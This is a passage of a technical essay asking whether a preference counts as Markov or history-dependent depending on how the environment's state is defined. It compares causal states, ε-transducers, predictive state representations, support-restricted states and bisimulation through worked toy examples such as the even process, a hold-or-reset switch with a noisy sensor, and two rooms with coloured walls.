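The values agree for more than these two plans. With either source, an even run becomes odd half the time, and an odd run always becomes even at the next step. Every plan that tells Ines when to press based on the run's parity therefore has the same value with either source. Either way, she has to remember one bit, the parity. Predicting the even process also requires that bit, but predicting the coin does not.

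Changing the preference can also change whether it is labelled history-dependent. Suppose Ines decides that a run of no 1s doesn't count. She now wants to press after 0 1 1 but has no reason to press after 0, although both histories lead to the same state in the even process, so her preference is history-dependent with either source.

### Does the label describe Ines?

This is arguably what it should mean for the environment to fix the state. In the even process, the parity of the run is a fact about the source as it is now, since it determines whether a 0 can come next, whereas with the coin it is only a fact about the record. Similarly, suppose someone drinks only milk bought this week. If milk goes sour, its age is part of its present condition, so her preference is about the milk as it is now. If milk never changed, her preference would only be about when it was bought.

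Shalizi and Crutchfield begin their account of patterns with an imaginary encyclopaedia from Borges, which sorts animals into classes such as those that belong to the Emperor and those that have just broken a flower vase. They object that we learn nothing about animals from this scheme. Sorting a coin's past flips by whether the latest run of 1s is even or odd is similarly uninformative, because it doesn't help us predict the next flip. The same sorting is useful for the even process, where what the source does next depends on whether the run is even or odd.

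In the even process, an agent whose only memory is the current causal state can always tell, even late in the record, whether Ines should press. With the coin, the causal state doesn't help it decide, and pressing would be right two times in three.

If somebody swaps the source overnight, Ines's preference goes from Markov to history-dependent, even though she wants the same thing, each plan is worth as much to her as before, and she may not have noticed the change. The ledger example already suggested that the label depends on the environment, but there the lock changed what an agent could achieve, because it made forging the entries impossible. The swap changes nothing that matters to Ines. Her case shows that we cannot read "history-dependent" as a description of an agent's character, in the way that we might call Tom superstitious.

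The uniqueness theorem does not help either, because it is about prediction. Shalizi and Crutchfield themselves remark that it is easy to invent tasks in which the best rule of behaviour does not use causal states, and Ines's coin task is such a task.

We could make the label depend only on the preference by calling a preference Markov only if it passes the check in every environment with the same interface. Nora's preference would still pass, since past tosses never matter to her. Ines's would fail because of the coin, even while she was watching the even process, where she wants the source to be in a certain condition when she presses. The stricter label would therefore misdescribe her preference there.

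I think it is better to accept that the label describes the match between a preference and an environment. The label can still be objective. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs and harmless to people, and "poisonous" is an objective description even though it depends on who is eating. But on this view we can't sort agents into two kinds without mentioning the world they live in.

The match can be fragile, however. Suppose the source in B emits 1 with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, and returns to A either way. With $q = 1$ this is the even process, and with $q = \tfrac12$ it is the fair coin. For every value of $q$ except ½, even and odd runs give different predictions, so there are two causal states with shares ⅔ and ⅓, and the complexity is 0.918 bits. At $q = \tfrac12$ the states merge and the complexity drops to zero. Jurgens and Crutchfield describe the general phenomenon, in which a process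 can look almost perfectly random and still have causal states that store correlations with the distant past. Ines's preference is Markov at $q = 0.501$ and history-dependent at $q = 0.5$, but she would have to watch several million symbols to tell the two sources apart reliably.

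## A switch that can be held or reset: predictive state representations

An observer who keeps track of the run in the even process always knows which hidden condition the source is in. In many systems, an agent can't be certain of the hidden condition however long it watches, and it can also change that condition by acting. Baltieri and colleagues give a small example with both features. A hidden switch is at 0 or 1. At each step the agent either *resets* the switch by a fair coin toss or *holds* it where it is. A sensor then reports the position with a fixed probability of error, which we can set at 0.1.

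Suppose the agent resets the switch and reads 1. The toss made both positions equally likely, so by Bayes' rule the chance $p$ that the switch is at 1 is

$$p = \frac{0.9 \cdot 0.5}{0.9 \cdot 0.5 + 0.1 \cdot 0.5} = 0.9.$$

If the agent holds and reads 1 again, the chance rises to $0.81/0.82 \approx 0.988$.

The next held reading will be 1 if the switch is at 1 and the sensor is right, or if the switch is at 0 and the sensor is wrong. The probability of a 1 is therefore $0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$, which is 0.82 after the first reading and about 0.890 after the second. Further 1s bring it closer to 0.9, which it would reach only if the agent were certain that the switch was at 1.

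### One state for every net count

The pattern is easier to see in odds. Each held reading of 1 multiplies the odds that the switch is at 1 by 9, and each 0 divides them by 9. The odds after a reset are therefore $9^d$, where $d$ is the number of 1s minus the number of 0s since then, counting the reading that came with the reset. (We can assume that the switch also starts from a fair toss, so the count is 0 before the first action.)

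| Readings since the reset | Net count $d$ | Chance that the switch is at 1 | Chance that the next held reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −2 | 0.012 | 0.110 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0.988 | 0.890 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0.999 | 0.899 |

The order of the readings makes no difference. Every test has the same probability after the readings 1, 1, 0 as after a single 1. Histories with different counts (the number of 1s minus the number of 0s) give different probabilities for the next held reading. The count can be any whole number, positive or negative, so the switch has infinitely many causal states, although it has only two positions.

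Barnett and Crutchfield call the causal states of a system with actions, together with the probabilities of moving between them, its *ε-transducer*. In the switch's ε-transducer, an agent that holds at count $d$ reads 1 with the probability in the last column and moves to $d+1$. Otherwise it reads 0 and moves to $d-1$. If the agent resets, it moves to 1 or −1 with equal probability, whatever its count was before.

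To carry the uniqueness proof for causal states over to the ε-transducer, Barnett and Crutchfield also require a rival grouping to match the ε-transducer's statistical complexity for every way of choosing actions. They need this condition because the complexity now depends on how the agent behaves, which determines how often it visits each state. An agent that always resets is at 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its current state takes one bit to record. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between holding and resetting, its state takes about 2.9 bits. Without the condition, a grouping that merged counts 5 and 6 could tie with the ε-transducer for an agent that never reaches those counts.

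### A table of rank two

The infinite table of histories against tests, which Singh and colleagues call the *system-dynamics matrix*, has a simple structure for the switch. Here is one corner of it:

| History | reset, 1 | hold, 1 | hold, 0 | hold, 1, hold, 1 | hold, 1, hold, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reset, 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| reset, 1, hold, 1 | 0.5 | 0.890 | 0.110 | 0.800 | 0.09 |
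| reset, 1, hold, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| reset, 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

If the entry under "hold, 1" is $x$, then the entry under "hold, 0" is $1 - x$ and the entry for two held 1s is $x - 0.09$. Three held 1s have probability $0.91x - 0.09$, and a held 1 followed by a reset that reads 1 has probability $0.5x$. The probability of every other test also has the form $\alpha + \beta x$. This is because a test with probability $u_1$ when the switch is at 1 and $u_0$ when it is at 0 has probability $p\,u_1 + (1-p)\,u_0$, and $p = (x - 0.1)/0.8$.

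The *rank* of a table is the smallest number of columns from which we can compute all the others as weighted sums. The switch's table has rank two, since the column "hold, 1" and a constant column are enough. The constant column belongs to the empty test, which has no actions or observations and always succeeds. The test "reset, 1", which always has probability ½, would also work. Singh and colleagues call the rank the *linear dimension* of the system, and the tests that supply the columns *core tests*. A *predictive state representation*, or PSR, describes the state after a history by the predictions for the core tests. For the switch, with the empty test and "hold, 1" as core tests, the state is the pair $(1, x)$.

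The update rule of a PSR is the same division of predictions that showed causal states to be Markov, with an action $a$ and an observation $o$ in place of the symbol. For a core test $q$ it gives

$$p(q \mid hao) = \frac{p(aoq \mid h)}{p(ao \mid h)}.$$

The numerator and the denominator are both predictions of tests from the old history, so both are weighted sums of the old core predictions. For the switch the rule becomes

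$$x \;\to\; \frac{x - 0.09}{x} \ \text{ after holding and reading 1}, \qquad x \;\to\; \frac{0.09}{1 - x} \ \text{ after holding and reading 0}.$$

After a reset, $x$ is 0.82 if the reading was 1 and 0.18 if it was 0. Starting from 0.82, holding the switch and reading 1 raises $x$ to $0.73/0.82 \approx 0.890$, and then holding it and reading 0 returns $x$ to 0.82. Someone with only these rules could predict every experiment on the switch without knowing that the switch exists or that the sensor is unreliable.

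Boots, Siddiqi and Gordon (2009) emphasise in *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* that the actions in a test are interventions. The entry under "hold, 1" is the probability of reading 1 if the agent were to hold, and it is defined even for an agent that always resets. If the table had only columns that begin with a reset, every row would be identical, and the switch would seem to have only one state.

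It may also take more than one action to tell states apart. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a system moves from its home condition to one of three others, an observation shows which one, and the system then returns home. On the way back, the outcome of one action shows whether the system was in condition 1, and the outcome of the other shows whether it was in condition 2. Tests that begin with the first action therefore cannot separate conditions 2 and 3, and tests that begin with the second cannot separate 1 and 3. Longer tests don't help, because the system is home again after one step. The predictive state avoids this problem because its definition includes every course of action.

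### Finite rank without a finite mechanism

Singh and colleagues compare the rank of the table with two older ways of representing the state: a window of the last few steps and a hidden mechanism with finitely many conditions.

As with the even process, no finite window of past steps is enough to predict the switch's readings. Suppose the last ten steps were all holds and the readings alternated between 1 and 0. The next held reading is 1 with probability 0.899 if the count before the window was 3, and with probability 0.101 if it was −3. The window is identical in both cases, and a longer one has the same problem. A table of finite rank can have infinitely many different rows, but a model with a finite window can produce only finitely many.

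The switch is itself a hidden mechanism, so a hidden-state model represents it easily. Singh and colleagues prove that a mechanism with $k$ hidden conditions never produces a table of rank more than $k$. The converse is false, and they cite a system, published by Herbert Jaeger in 1998, that has linear dimension 3 but that no finite hidden-state model can reproduce. No finite window can reproduce it either, because a window model is a special case of a hidden-state model. They attribute the difference to the PSR's update rule, which may contain negative numbers, like the −0.09 above, whereas the parameters of a hidden mechanism are probabilities. A PSR with negative numbers can still have an equivalent finite mechanism, as the switch does, but negative numbers also allow behaviour that no finite mechanism can produce.

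It is not hard to construct a source like this. Let it emit runs of 0s, each ended by a single 1, and let a run of $n$ 0s have probability proportional to

$$2^{-n}\left(1 + \tfrac12\cos n\right),$$

with $n$ in radians. If $m$ 0s have appeared since the last 1, the chance of exactly $j$ more depends on $\cos(m+j) = \cos m\cos j - \sin m \sin j$. Every row of the table is therefore a weighted sum of three fixed rows, and the rank is three. In a finite mechanism, on the other hand, the probability of a run of $n$ 0s comes from applying the same table of non-negative numbers $n$ times. By the Perron–Frobenius theory of such tables, if we divide that probability by $2^{-n}$, the result must settle into a repeating cycle as $n$ grows. But $\cos n$ never settles into a cycle, because a whole number of radians never adds up to a whole number of turns. So no finite mechanism can produce these runs,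 although three numbers are enough to predict them.

### Different lists, one grouping

PSRs and causal states group histories in the same way. Two histories give the same predictions for every test exactly when they give the same predictions for the core tests, because every other prediction is a weighted sum of the core predictions. Baltieri and colleagues therefore treat the ε-transducer as an idealised PSR that uses all the tests at once.

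We have some choice, however, in which numbers to list. For the switch, we could replace the pair $(1, x)$ with the predictions of "hold, 1" and "hold, 0", or with the chances that the switch is at 1 and at 0. The belief about the hidden switch is therefore the PSR in different coordinates. Boots and colleagues generalize this with *transformed* PSRs, which allow any invertible linear change to the list. For instance, we could use $(1, 5x - 2)$, whose second entry is 2.1 when $x = 0.82$ and so cannot be a probability. Their algorithm uses this freedom to choose coordinates from the data, and it learned a model of a simulated robot's surroundings that was good enough for planning.

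Even the number of core tests depends on the kind of formula we allow. Singh and colleagues discuss a system with five places in a row. The action "float" moves it one place left or right at random and always reads 0. The action "reset" moves it to the far right, and reads 1 only if it was already there. A linear PSR needs five core tests, but two are enough if we allow non-linear formulas. As the agent floats after a reset, the chance that another reset would read 1 goes 1, ½, ½, ⅜, ⅜ and so on, falling on every other float. This chance and the chance that a reset would read 1 after one more float together determine how many floats there have been since the last reset, and that number determines every other prediction. In another of their examples, a register of $k$ bits with only one bit visible, a linear PSR needs $2^k$ core tests and a non-linear one needs $k+1$.

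If any formula were allowed, a single whole number, the net count, would be enough for the switch. The length of the list therefore measures how convenient the calculation is. Histories are grouped the same way whichever list is used.

### Smallest predictor and smallest generator

We now have three measures of a system's size, and they always come in the same order. Singh and colleagues proved that the rank is at most the number of conditions in the smallest hidden mechanism. That number is at most the number of causal states, because the causal states and their transitions are themselves a mechanism that produces the right observations.

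| System | Linear dimension | Smallest hidden mechanism | Causal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| even process | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| hold-or-reset switch | 2 | 2 | infinitely many, one for each net count |
| float and reset | 5 | 5 | infinitely many, one for each number of floats |
| runs with the cosine | 3 | none that is finite | infinitely many, one for each number of 0s |

As before, the even process has two causal states if the record starts after a 0. A mechanism may be much larger than the smallest one that produces the same output. Boots and Gordon (2010), in *Predictive State Temporal Difference Learning*, note that a PSR can sometimes compress a hidden-state model by an arbitrarily large factor without loss. For example, the ring of hidden conditions that produced fair coin flips would still have rank one if it had a thousand conditions.

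The smallest mechanism and the smallest predictor can differ in size even though both produce the same probabilities. An example from Barnett and Crutchfield shows where the extra states come from. A device receives a bit at each step and sends one out. In condition A, it copies the bit and then stays in A or moves to B, with equal probability. In condition B, it either copies the bit and stays in B or flips the bit and moves to A, also with equal probability.

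An observer who sees a flip knows that the device is now in A. After one copy, the device is equally likely to be in A or B, and after $n$ copies the odds are $n$ to 1 in favour of B. The chance that the next bit is flipped is therefore 0 right after a flip, ¼ after one copy, ⅓ after two and ⅜ after three, and it approaches ½ as the copies continue. The observer has to count the copies since the last flip, and the count has no upper limit. The device needs one bit of memory on average, because it is in A half the time, whereas the observer needs about 2.71 bits.

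The device can work with less because its condition contains information that the record doesn't. It moves to B at a particular moment without giving any sign, while the observer can only become more confident that it has moved. Likewise, the coin toss sets the switch's position at once, but the agent has to build up its estimate one reading at a time.

Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study the difference for a practical reason. They want to test AI agents in the smallest simulation that an agent could not distinguish from the real environment. They show that merging the states that behave alike in a working simulation doesn't always produce the smallest one, and they know of no general method that does. They can always reach a minimum if they allow "probabilities" below zero, but nobody can run such a simulation step by step, because an event cannot happen with probability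 −0.1. If the simulation's state may contain only information from past actions and observations, merging always leads to the smallest simulation of that kind, the ε-transducer, whatever the starting point.

The smallest mechanism need not be unique either. Suppose the switch has a 0.1 chance, whenever the agent holds it, of slipping to the other position just before the reading. In one two-condition model, the conditions are the switch at 0 and the switch at 1, and from 1 the next held reading is 1 with probability 0.82. Because of the slips, the agent's estimate $p$ always stays between 0.01 and 0.99. We can therefore build another model whose two conditions stand for "at 1 with probability 0.99" and "at 1 with probability 0.01". From the first of these, the next held reading is 1 with probability 0.814.

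The two models have different mechanisms but give every test the same probability, so no experiment on the interface could tell us which one was inside the box. Neither can be made smaller, because the rank is two. An agent using the second model would assign different numbers to its beliefs, but it could convert them to the first model's numbers with a fixed formula, and it would group histories in the same way.

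### What "minimal" has to mean

If the proposal defined the state as the smallest mechanism that reproduces the environment's behaviour, it would fail the uniqueness requirement, because the slipping switch has many such mechanisms. It would also be useless for judging preferences, because the check for a Markov preference compares two histories that lead to the same state, and a history doesn't determine the switch's position. After a reset and a reading of 1, for example, the switch could be in either position.

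Counting states doesn't tell us which grouping of histories is minimal, even if we consider only predictors. Suppose somebody records the net count and also the last reading, which she doesn't need. Her grouping has infinitely many states, the same infinite number as the grouping by net count alone. We can tell that hers is wasteful only because each of her groups lies inside one of the net-count groups. For a system like the switch, "minimal" therefore has to mean *coarsest*, so the predictive state merges every pair of histories it can without losing a prediction. Only one grouping does this, and it exists whether or not the system has a finite mechanism or a finite rank.

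Even infinitely many states don't hold everything an agent could care about. Suppose Omar wants an unbroken record and gets a reward of 1 if, after his next action, all the readings since the last reset are 1s. If he has reset and read 1, holding is worth 0.82 to him. If he has reset and read 1, 1, 0, holding is worth nothing because his record is already broken. Resetting is worth 0.5 in both cases.

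| Readings since the reset | Net count | Hold | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both histories lead to the same state but his ranking reverses, so his preference is history-dependent.

Vera's wish seems sillier. She wants to reset the switch when the net count is exactly six, because six is her lucky number. Her preference is Markov, because two histories in the same state always have the same count. The next held reading is 1 with probability 0.899986 at a count of five and 0.899998 at a count of six. She has probably never noticed this difference of about 12 in a million, and it plays no part in her reasons, but it makes five and six different states, so her superstition is a preference about the present state of the switch.

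## The same switch under a fixed controller

The net count can reach six only if somebody keeps holding the switch. Baltieri and colleagues connect the switch to a controller that never holds it more than twice in a row. After each reset, the controller holds the switch once. It resets again if the reading from that hold is 0, and holds once more before resetting if the reading is 1. The reading that comes with a reset doesn't affect what the controller does next.

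Under this controller, the net count stays between −2 and 3, so it never reaches six. The switch still has a separate causal state for a count of six, because the definition also covers actions the controller never takes. We could instead define the state by what can happen under the controller, and it would then be a property of the environment and the agent together.

### Three things to predict

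Baltieri and colleagues distinguish three prediction problems that share the same actions and observations. In the *environment* problem, we predict the readings under any sequence of actions. This gives the causal states we already have, one for every net count.

In the *agent* problem, we predict the actions under any sequence of readings. Two histories lead to the same state of the agent if it would respond the same way to any readings that followed. The controller has three such states: about to reset, about to hold for the first time, and about to hold for the second time. A reading of 1 separates the two holding states, because the controller then holds again in one case and resets in the other. Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex*, describe agents in the same way and point out that the memory a strategy uses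 depends on its input. If every reading were 0, the controller would alternate between two states and use one bit. If every reading were 1, it would cycle through all three and use about 1.58 bits.

In the *joint* problem, we predict the pairs of action and reading that the connected system produces. Nobody supplies anything from outside, so the joint process is a source like the even process, except that it emits pairs. It has five causal states:

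| Readings since the reset | Net count | What the controller does next | Chance that the next reading is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | hold | 0.82 |
| 0 | −1 | hold | 0.18 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | hold | 0.890 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | hold | 0.5 |
| any others | −2, −1, 0, 1 or 3 | reset | 0.5 |

Neither the net count nor the joint state determines the other. The readings 1, 1, 0 and a single 1 both have a net count of 1 and lead to the same state of the switch, but they lead to different joint states because the controller resets after 1, 1, 0 and holds after a single 1. The readings 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0 have net counts of 3 and −2, but they lead to the same joint state because the controller is about to reset in both cases, which erases the difference.

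### Marking the actions the controller never takes

Baltieri and colleagues also define a state that is about the environment but takes the controller into account. They call an action *supported* after a history if the connected system has some chance of taking it there. For a supported action $a$, we can calculate the chance of each observation $o$ from the joint process:

$$p(o \mid h, a) = \frac{p(a, o \mid h)}{\sum_{o'} p(a, o' \mid h)}.$$

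For an unsupported action, the denominator is zero, so the definition replaces that observation and every later one with a failure symbol. Two histories lead to the same *support-restricted* state if they give the same predictions, failures included, for every sequence of actions.

The switch under the controller has six of these states. Five correspond to the rows of the table, and the sixth is the failure state, which the system enters if we ask what would happen after an unsupported action. There are now six states instead of infinitely many because we no longer have to predict a long run of holds.

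Baltieri and colleagues prove that the joint state always determines the support-restricted state. Suppose two histories lead to the same joint state. Each action-observation pair then has the same probability after both histories, so the same actions are supported and the formula gives the same predictions for them. After any pair that can occur, the two longer histories again share a joint state, so the argument repeats at every later step. The number of support-restricted states is therefore at most the number of joint states, plus one for failure.

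Not counting failure, the environment can have fewer support-restricted states than the joint process has states. Suppose a gambler bets on the fair coin with probability 0.7 after tails and 0.3 after heads. The joint process has two states, because the last toss helps predict whether he bets next. But both actions are supported after either toss and the coin is always fair, so the environment has only one support-restricted state.

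The unrestricted states have no such relation to the joint states. In the switch example, we can't work out the net count from the joint state "about to reset", or whether the controller will hold from a net count of 1. If the environment's state and the agent's state are together enough to predict the joint process, they determine the joint state. They are enough here, and the nine combinations of net count and controller state that the controller produces merge into five joint states. But Baltieri and colleagues have to assume that the pair is enough, and multiplying the number of environment states by the number of agent states gives no useful limit on the number of joint states when either number is infinite.

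An action is supported if it has any nonzero probability, so a tiny change in the controller can change the restricted states. If the controller presses the wrong button once in a million steps, every action is supported after every history. The restricted states are then the net counts again, and there are infinitely many of them. By the theorem, the joint process must also have infinitely many states.

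### Resetting after ten holds

Leo gets a reward of 1 each time he resets the switch after exactly ten held readings. We can compare two plans for the next eleven steps, after two histories that both have a net count of 1:

| History | Reset now, then hold ten times | Hold ten times, then reset |
|---|---|---|
| reset and read 1 | 0 | 1 |
| reset and read 1, then ten held readings, five of them 1s | 1 | 0 |

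Under the unrestricted definition, both histories lead to the same state, but Leo's ranking reverses between them because he cares about the number of holds, which doesn't affect the switch's behavior. His preference is therefore history-dependent.

Now suppose Leo operates the switch himself and always follows his preference, which is to hold ten times and then reset. Resetting is unsupported until he has held ten times, so histories with different numbers of holds lead to different support-restricted states. There are 65 states that combine a number of holds, up to nine, with a possible net count, plus one state after ten holds, when he always resets. Leo's reward depends only on the number of holds and his action, and each of these 66 states determines the number of holds, so his preference is Markov.

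Support-restricted states break the requirement that the state must not depend on the preference being judged. Leo's preference determines his policy, and his policy determines the states we use to judge his preference. If he came to prefer eleven holds, the states would change too, and his preference would again count as Markov. The same happens with Tom. If he always bets after tails and never after heads, the last toss becomes part of the state and his preference is Markov.

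This problem arises for any agent that never randomises. If the agent acts differently after two histories, different actions are supported after them, so the histories belong to different support-restricted states. The agent therefore looks Markov relative to the states that its behaviour defines, however much that behaviour depends on the past.

If we avoid the circle by taking the states from somebody else's policy, an agent with a Markov reward can appear to care about the past. Dana has such a reward, as Nora does, and gets 1 for every reading of 1. Under the original controller, the readings 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0 lead to the same support-restricted state. Dana would hold after 1, 1, 1, when the next reading is 1 with probability 0.899, and reset after 0, 0, when holding would give a 1 with probability 0.110. Her ranking of the two actions reverses within one state, but only because her expectations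 differ.

To check whether a preference is Markov, we need each future to have the same probability after equivalent histories. Being in the same support-restricted state guarantees this only for futures the controller can produce. We could compare only supported plans, but this controller never randomises, so each history has exactly one supported plan. That leaves no plans to rank against each other, so every preference passes the check, including Leo's.

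### What would happen on the eleventh hold

The proposal therefore needs the unrestricted definition. The check requires an agent to rank plans, including those it will reject, so the state must contain whatever would affect any of them. The unrestricted definition is also the only one of the two that gives Leo and Dana the same states.

The definition can still leave out actions that an agent is unable to take. Baltieri and colleagues count an action as unsupported if the agent cannot carry it out or if its policy gives the action zero probability. We can include inability in the interface, which we fix before considering the agent's goals. But if an agent could hold the switch a third time and never chooses to, leaving out the third hold would make the state depend on its policy again. Inability and choice may be hard to distinguish for a controller whose wiring determines every action.

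A drawback of the unrestricted definition is that whether a preference is Markov can depend on events that never happen. Imagine a second switch that is identical except that it jams permanently on the eleventh hold in a row, and the sensor reads 0 from then on. Leo never holds more than ten times in a row, so his records would look the same with either switch. But on the second switch, the number of holds since the last reset affects the probability of some tests because it determines how soon the switch would jam. The number is therefore part of the state, and Leo's preference is Markov. (Once the switch has jammed he can't reset it, so no plan earns him anything.) Counting from the first reset, this switch has 67 unrestricted states, which are the 66 we found for Leo and one for "jammed".

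So Leo's habit of stopping at ten has the same effect on the support-restricted states as a real fault has on the unrestricted ones. The unrestricted definition distinguishes the habit from the fault, but only by what would happen on an eleventh hold, which Leo will never make. This is reasonable, because a bridge's strength is also a fact about its present condition, even if its owner never lets a heavy lorry cross it.

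Finding out which switch we have is harder. Barnett and Crutchfield note that one can construct the ε-transducer from a record of a joint process only if the input meets certain requirements. A record made under the original controller could never be enough, because a switch that jammed on the third hold would produce the same record. Baltieri and colleagues raise the same issue for AI systems, where a compact model learned from an agent's own runs may describe the agent and environment together and fail to predict what the environment would do if the agent acted differently. Learning the unrestricted states requires experiments or assumptions about the mechanism.

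### The same choice in bisimulation

Researchers face a parallel choice when the states are already given and they want to merge those that behave alike. A *bisimulation* groups states so that members of a group have equal reward and equal chances of moving to each group under every action. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, defined an *on-policy* version, which replaces "under every action" with an average over the actions a given policy takes. For two states $s$ and $t$ to share a group under policy $\pi$, their average rewards must match,

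$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid t)\, r(t,a),$$

and so must their average chances of moving to each group. Castro's reason was that the ordinary version lets an action the policy never takes keep two states apart.

Like support restriction, the on-policy version can split states as well as merge them, as *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out. Suppose that in both $s$ and $t$ the left action gives reward 1, the right action gives reward 0, and the process then ends. The states are bisimilar, but a policy that goes left in $s$ and right in $t$ separates them. If the rewards in $t$ are swapped, the states are no longer bisimilar, but a policy that always takes the action with reward 1 merges them.

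The on-policy version suits evaluating or improving one particular policy. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes similarity measures that consider every action as too pessimistic for that purpose. Kemertas and Jepson (2022), in *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics*, group states by how similar they are under the current policy, use the groups to find a better policy, and then regroup the states under the new one. They prove limits on how far the policy can end up from the best one, even if it never settles, and recommend small policy changes because these also keep changes in the grouping small. In this method the states and the policy depend on each other by design, which does no harm because the reward stays fixed and nobody uses the groups to judge the reward.

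## Two rooms and a wall colour: bisimulation and the role of reward

Ordinary bisimulation does not depend on a policy, but it does use the reward, which the predictive definition leaves out. For example, suppose a building has two rooms, left and right. The walls of both rooms are the same colour, either red or blue, and that colour never changes. At each step the agent moves to the other room or stays, then sees which room it is in and what colour the walls are.

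After its first observation, the agent is in one of four predictive states: left red, left blue, right red or right blue. The test "stay, and see a red right-hand room" has probability 1 in the right red state and 0 in the other three, and each of those has a similar test of its own.

Some agents don't need all four. Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, give the example of a robot washing dishes in a kitchen. New wallpaper doesn't affect its task, so a bisimulation can group situations by where the dishes are and how dirty they are, and ignore the walls.

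### Five rewards for one building

Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, give a compact definition. A grouping of states is a bisimulation if any two states $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same group satisfy, for every action $a$ and every group $G$,

$$r(s_1, a) = r(s_2, a), \qquad \sum_{s \in G} P(s \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s \in G} P(s \mid s_2, a).$$

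Putting each state in its own group always satisfies this, so the interesting bisimulation is the coarsest one, which *DeepMDP* (2019) describes as having the fewest groups. Bisimulation came from computer science, where researchers used it to compare transition systems and concurrent processes. According to *Realizable Abstractions* (2025), Givan and colleagues adopted it in 2003 to shrink Markov decision processes.

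Suppose the agent receives 1 at every step it begins in certain rooms and 0 otherwise, whichever action it takes. These are the coarsest bisimulations for five such rewards:

| The agent receives 1 for being | Groups | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| nowhere | all four states together | 1 |
| on the right | right; left | 2 |
| between red walls | red; blue | 2 |
| on the right and between red walls | right red; left red; both blue states | 3 |
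| in right red or left blue | right red and left blue; left red and right blue | 2 |

In the last row, an agent that knew only its group would know neither its room nor the colour of the walls. It would know whether its room gave a reward and that moving would change this, which is enough to get the most reward. *DeepMDP* notes that knowing the group is enough in general, because any given action has the same value in bisimilar states if the agent acts optimally afterwards.

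### Splitting groups until nothing changes

A standard way to find the coarsest bisimulation is *partition refinement*, which Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, mentions as an early example of refining an abstraction in steps. We start with groups that have equal rewards and split any group whose members have different chances of reaching some group. For the reward for being on the right and between red walls, the steps are:

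1. Only right red pays, so the first groups are {right red} and {left red, left blue, right blue}.
2. Moving from left red leads to the first group, while moving from either blue state leads to the second. We therefore split left red from the blue states.
3. From either blue state, both actions lead back to {left blue, right blue}, so no further split is needed.

Like the blue states, left red gives no reward, but it is one step away from right red, which does. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's, an agent that acts optimally can expect a total reward of 10 starting from right red, 9 from left red and 0 from either blue state.

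The procedure never separates two states that share a group in some bisimulation. They start together because they have equal rewards. As long as every current group consists of whole groups of that bisimulation, the two states have equal chances of reaching each current group, so no split separates them. The result is therefore at least as coarse as every other bisimulation. Only one bisimulation can have this property, so the result meets the requirement of uniqueness, as the predictive state does.

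### Everybody passes on their own states

Bisimulation does less well on the requirement that the state not depend on the preference being judged. Suppose Hugo wants to be in the right room, and we judge him using the states bisimulation gives for somebody who wants red walls. The red right room and the red left room are then one state, but Hugo would stay in the first and move from the second. His ranking of staying and moving reverses within a state, so he counts as history-dependent, although he cares only about which room he is in now.

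The next table shows which rewards depend only on the group. Each row is a reward used to build the groups, and each column is a reward we might evaluate on them.

| Groups built from the reward for | Right | Red | Right and red | Right red or left blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | no | no | no |
| right | yes | no | no | no |
| red | no | yes | no | no |
| right and red | no | yes | yes | no |
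| right red or left blue | no | no | no | yes |
| the four predictive states | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Whenever we use the same reward to build the groups and to judge on them, the answer is yes. This is true of every environment and every reward, including rewards that depend on the distant past. To prove it, let the states be complete histories. Zhang and colleagues build a decision process of this kind, and *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) also applies bisimulation to the set of all histories. Now choose any reward $R(h,a)$, however it depends on the past, and take the coarsest bisimulation. If $h$ and $h'$ are in the same group, the first condition gives

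$$R(h,a) = R(h',a) \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

so $R$ depends only on the group and the action. By the second condition, the group and the action also determine the chances of reaching each group next, so the groups have the Markov property. $R$ is therefore a Markov reward on these states. The proof uses no property of $R$, so no reward can fail.

The rankings of plans agree too, provided that plans respond only to the groups the agent passes through, which have now taken the place of its observations. Let $W_n(h,\pi)$ be the value of plan $\pi$ after history $h$ with $n$ steps to go, let $a$ be the plan's first action, and let $\pi_G$ be the rest of the plan if the agent lands in group $G$. Then

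$$W_n(h,\pi) = R(h,a) + \gamma \sum_G P(G \mid h,a)\, W_{n-1}(G,\pi_G),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount. With no steps left, every value is zero. If the values with $n-1$ steps left depend only on the group, then so do the values with $n$ steps left, because $R$ and the chances of reaching each group are the same for all its members.

Tom likes betting after tails and dislikes betting after heads, so his preference is history-dependent on the predictive states of the coin. If we compute a bisimulation from his reward, the histories that end in tails form one group, those that end in heads form another, and the empty history forms a third. The state now includes the last toss, so his preference is Markov. For Nora, who wants money, the same method puts all the coin's histories in a single group.

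Bisimulation can also ignore differences that matter for prediction. Omar wants an unbroken record of 1s from the switch, so his prospects are the same after every broken record, whatever the net count. All broken records form one group, although they belong to infinitely many predictive states. The readings "1" and "1, 1, 0" share a predictive state but fall into different groups, because only the first is unbroken. His groups are therefore neither coarser nor finer than the predictive states.

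Building a state from a preference makes sense when we want to know what an agent must remember to act on that preference. It cannot tell us whether the preference concerns the past, because under this construction no one's preferences would count as concerning the past.

### Other ways of merging states

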